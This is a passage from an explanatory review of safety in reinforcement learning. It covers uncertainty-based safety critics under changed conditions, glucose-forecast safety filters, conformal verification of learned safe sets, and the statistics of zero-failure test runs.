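| Single estimate | 42 | 49 | 19 | 35 |
| Dropout | 33 | 60 | 21 | 23 |
| Ensemble | 18 | 57 | 25 | 15 |
| SEVI | 18 | 43 | 14 | 9 |

Under the changed conditions, the ensemble missed more than three times as many dangers but raised fewer false alarms. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on dangerous and safe cases, fell only from 0.79 to 0.64, which obscures the increase in missed dangers. SEVI's critic did best overall but still missed 43% of the unsafe runs.

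The dropout critic missed far more dangers under the changed conditions, yet its calibration error fell from 0.29 to 0.13, which would wrongly suggest that it had improved. The proportion of dangerous cases probably differed between the two calibration tests. The ensemble's AUROC, which doesn't depend on that proportion, stayed close to 0.9, while its average precision, which does, fell from 0.87 to 0.21.

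SEVI switches to a recovery policy if either the risk or the uncertainty is too high. In three-hour training sessions on the real arm, it averaged 15 unsafe events per session, compared with 32 when only the risk could trigger recovery. This supports using uncertainty as a second warning, though each average comes from only three sessions.

The detection results are harder to interpret. Under the changed conditions, the false alarm rate was 36% with the risk estimate alone and 9% with both triggers, even though a second trigger can only add alarms if the risk threshold stays the same. The two versions must therefore have differed in something else, such as their thresholds.

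### New patients

A policy that met its safety constraint in training can still violate safety requirements when the environment changes. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms to manage simulated diabetes. Each policy learned from one patient and then treated nine others. With the new patients, the share of time that blood glucose stayed in the healthy range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points for seven of the algorithms (from 87.3% to 76.7% for CPO). The eighth kept glucose in that range less than 40% of the time for both the familiar patient and the new ones.

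Kwon and colleagues then added a filter that forecasts glucose over the next two hours and discourages actions that would take it too low. Glucose below 70 milligrams per decilitre is dangerous, but the filter uses a limit of 80 to allow for forecasting errors. They prove that if the probability of the forecast being more than 10 too high at any point is at most α, a permitted action is safe with probability at least 1 − α. The forecasts were off by about 3 on average, but this doesn't show how often they were more than 10 too high.

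### Sampling a learned safe set

Instead of asking whether an estimate is right in general, researchers can put an upper limit on how often its "safe" label is wrong. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, do this for a network that has learned the safety value. Their procedure tests the set of states that the network gives a value above some threshold:

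1. Draw N states at random from the set.
2. Simulate the learned safety policy from each state and record the smallest margin on the way.
3. Count the k runs in which the margin reaches zero or less.
4. Choose a small β and find a failure rate ε that satisfies Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, where the sum runs from i = 0 to k and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs from N.

The sum is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if a fraction ε of the set fails. So, with confidence 1 − β, failure is unavoidable from at most a fraction ε of the set.

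In one test, three cars had to avoid one another. Each moved at a constant speed and could only steer, so the problem had nine dimensions, too many for the grid method. Of 3,684,118 sampled states, 731 led to a collision. With 90% confidence, at least 99.979% of the set they were sampled from is safe.

Lin and Bansal prove that conformal prediction gives the same guarantees at any chosen confidence level. Conformal prediction is a general method for attaching error rates to predictions by ranking new cases against a random sample of old ones. Here the ranking uses the smallest margin in each run. Because N − k of the sampled runs stayed safe, another state drawn in the same way will stay safe with probability at least (N − k)/(N + 1), averaged over possible samples.

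If the failure rate is too high, the engineer can raise the threshold, which shrinks the set by removing states whose values were only slightly positive. The network's errors matter most in those states. An earlier version of the method raised the threshold until the sample contained no failures, so a few bad errors could make it exclude a large safe region. In the example with three cars, accepting some failures lowered the guaranteed safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% but increased the volume of the set from 0.56 to 0.81.

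A second correction is to retrain the network on the margins from simulated runs, giving more weight to errors that make a state look safer than it is. For a simulated rocket that had to land without entering forbidden zones, no threshold on the original network gave a set of states that was 99.99% safe. After retraining, Lin and Bansal obtained such a set, with a volume of 0.19.

The count of failures is conservative because it can count a run against the set even if a better policy could have avoided the failure. A run that stays safe proves that failure was avoidable from its starting state in this simulator, at least until the run ended. The guarantee doesn't cover simulator errors, disturbances such as wind, or anything after the simulated period.

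The percentage also depends on how the researchers sampled the states. Suppose 0.02% of the set is unsafe, and all the unsafe states have one car between the other two, the arrangement Lin and Bansal think is hardest to learn. If real traffic often produces that arrangement, the cars will encounter unsafe states much more than 0.02% of the time.

### Zero failures in n runs

Testing the finished policy directly avoids any doubt about how an estimate relates to behaviour. Suppose the policy completes n independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

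p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is Lin and Bansal's formula with k = 0 and β = 0.05. After 100 successful runs, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. To get below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs, and one in a million takes 3 million. With only 15 runs, the number that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used in each test of safety, the failure rate could still be as high as 18%.

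The bound fails if the runs aren't independent. Suppose 100 runs use each of ten layouts ten times, and the layout alone decides whether the robot crashes. The test then contains only ten independent results, and the failure rate could be as high as 26%. For the same reason, 1,000 steps in one run don't count as 1,000 tests.

It also fails if someone picks the policy because it passed. A policy with a true failure rate of 3% has a 4.8% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure. If a team tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 62%. The team needs to test the policy it picks on new runs. Lin and Bansal face a similar problem when they look for the largest set that meets their target, but they use a β of 10⁻¹⁶, so even if they tried 1,000 sets on the same samples, the chance of a false guarantee would be at most 10⁻¹³.

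A combined result can hide a bad task, just as an average hides bad states. Haroon and Fleming also tested their finished policies and pooled the episodes from all fifteen tasks. They estimated a 22.4% probability of exceeding the cost limit, compared with 62.7% for policies that imitated every recorded run. The pooled figure can't show whether the Swimmer policies are safe.

Finally, the test runs have to resemble the conditions of use. Three thousand successful stops with new brakes don't show whether the agent can stop with worn ones, and a simulator can't produce a failure that its model leaves out. If the agent keeps learning after the test, the bound applies only to the policy that was tested.
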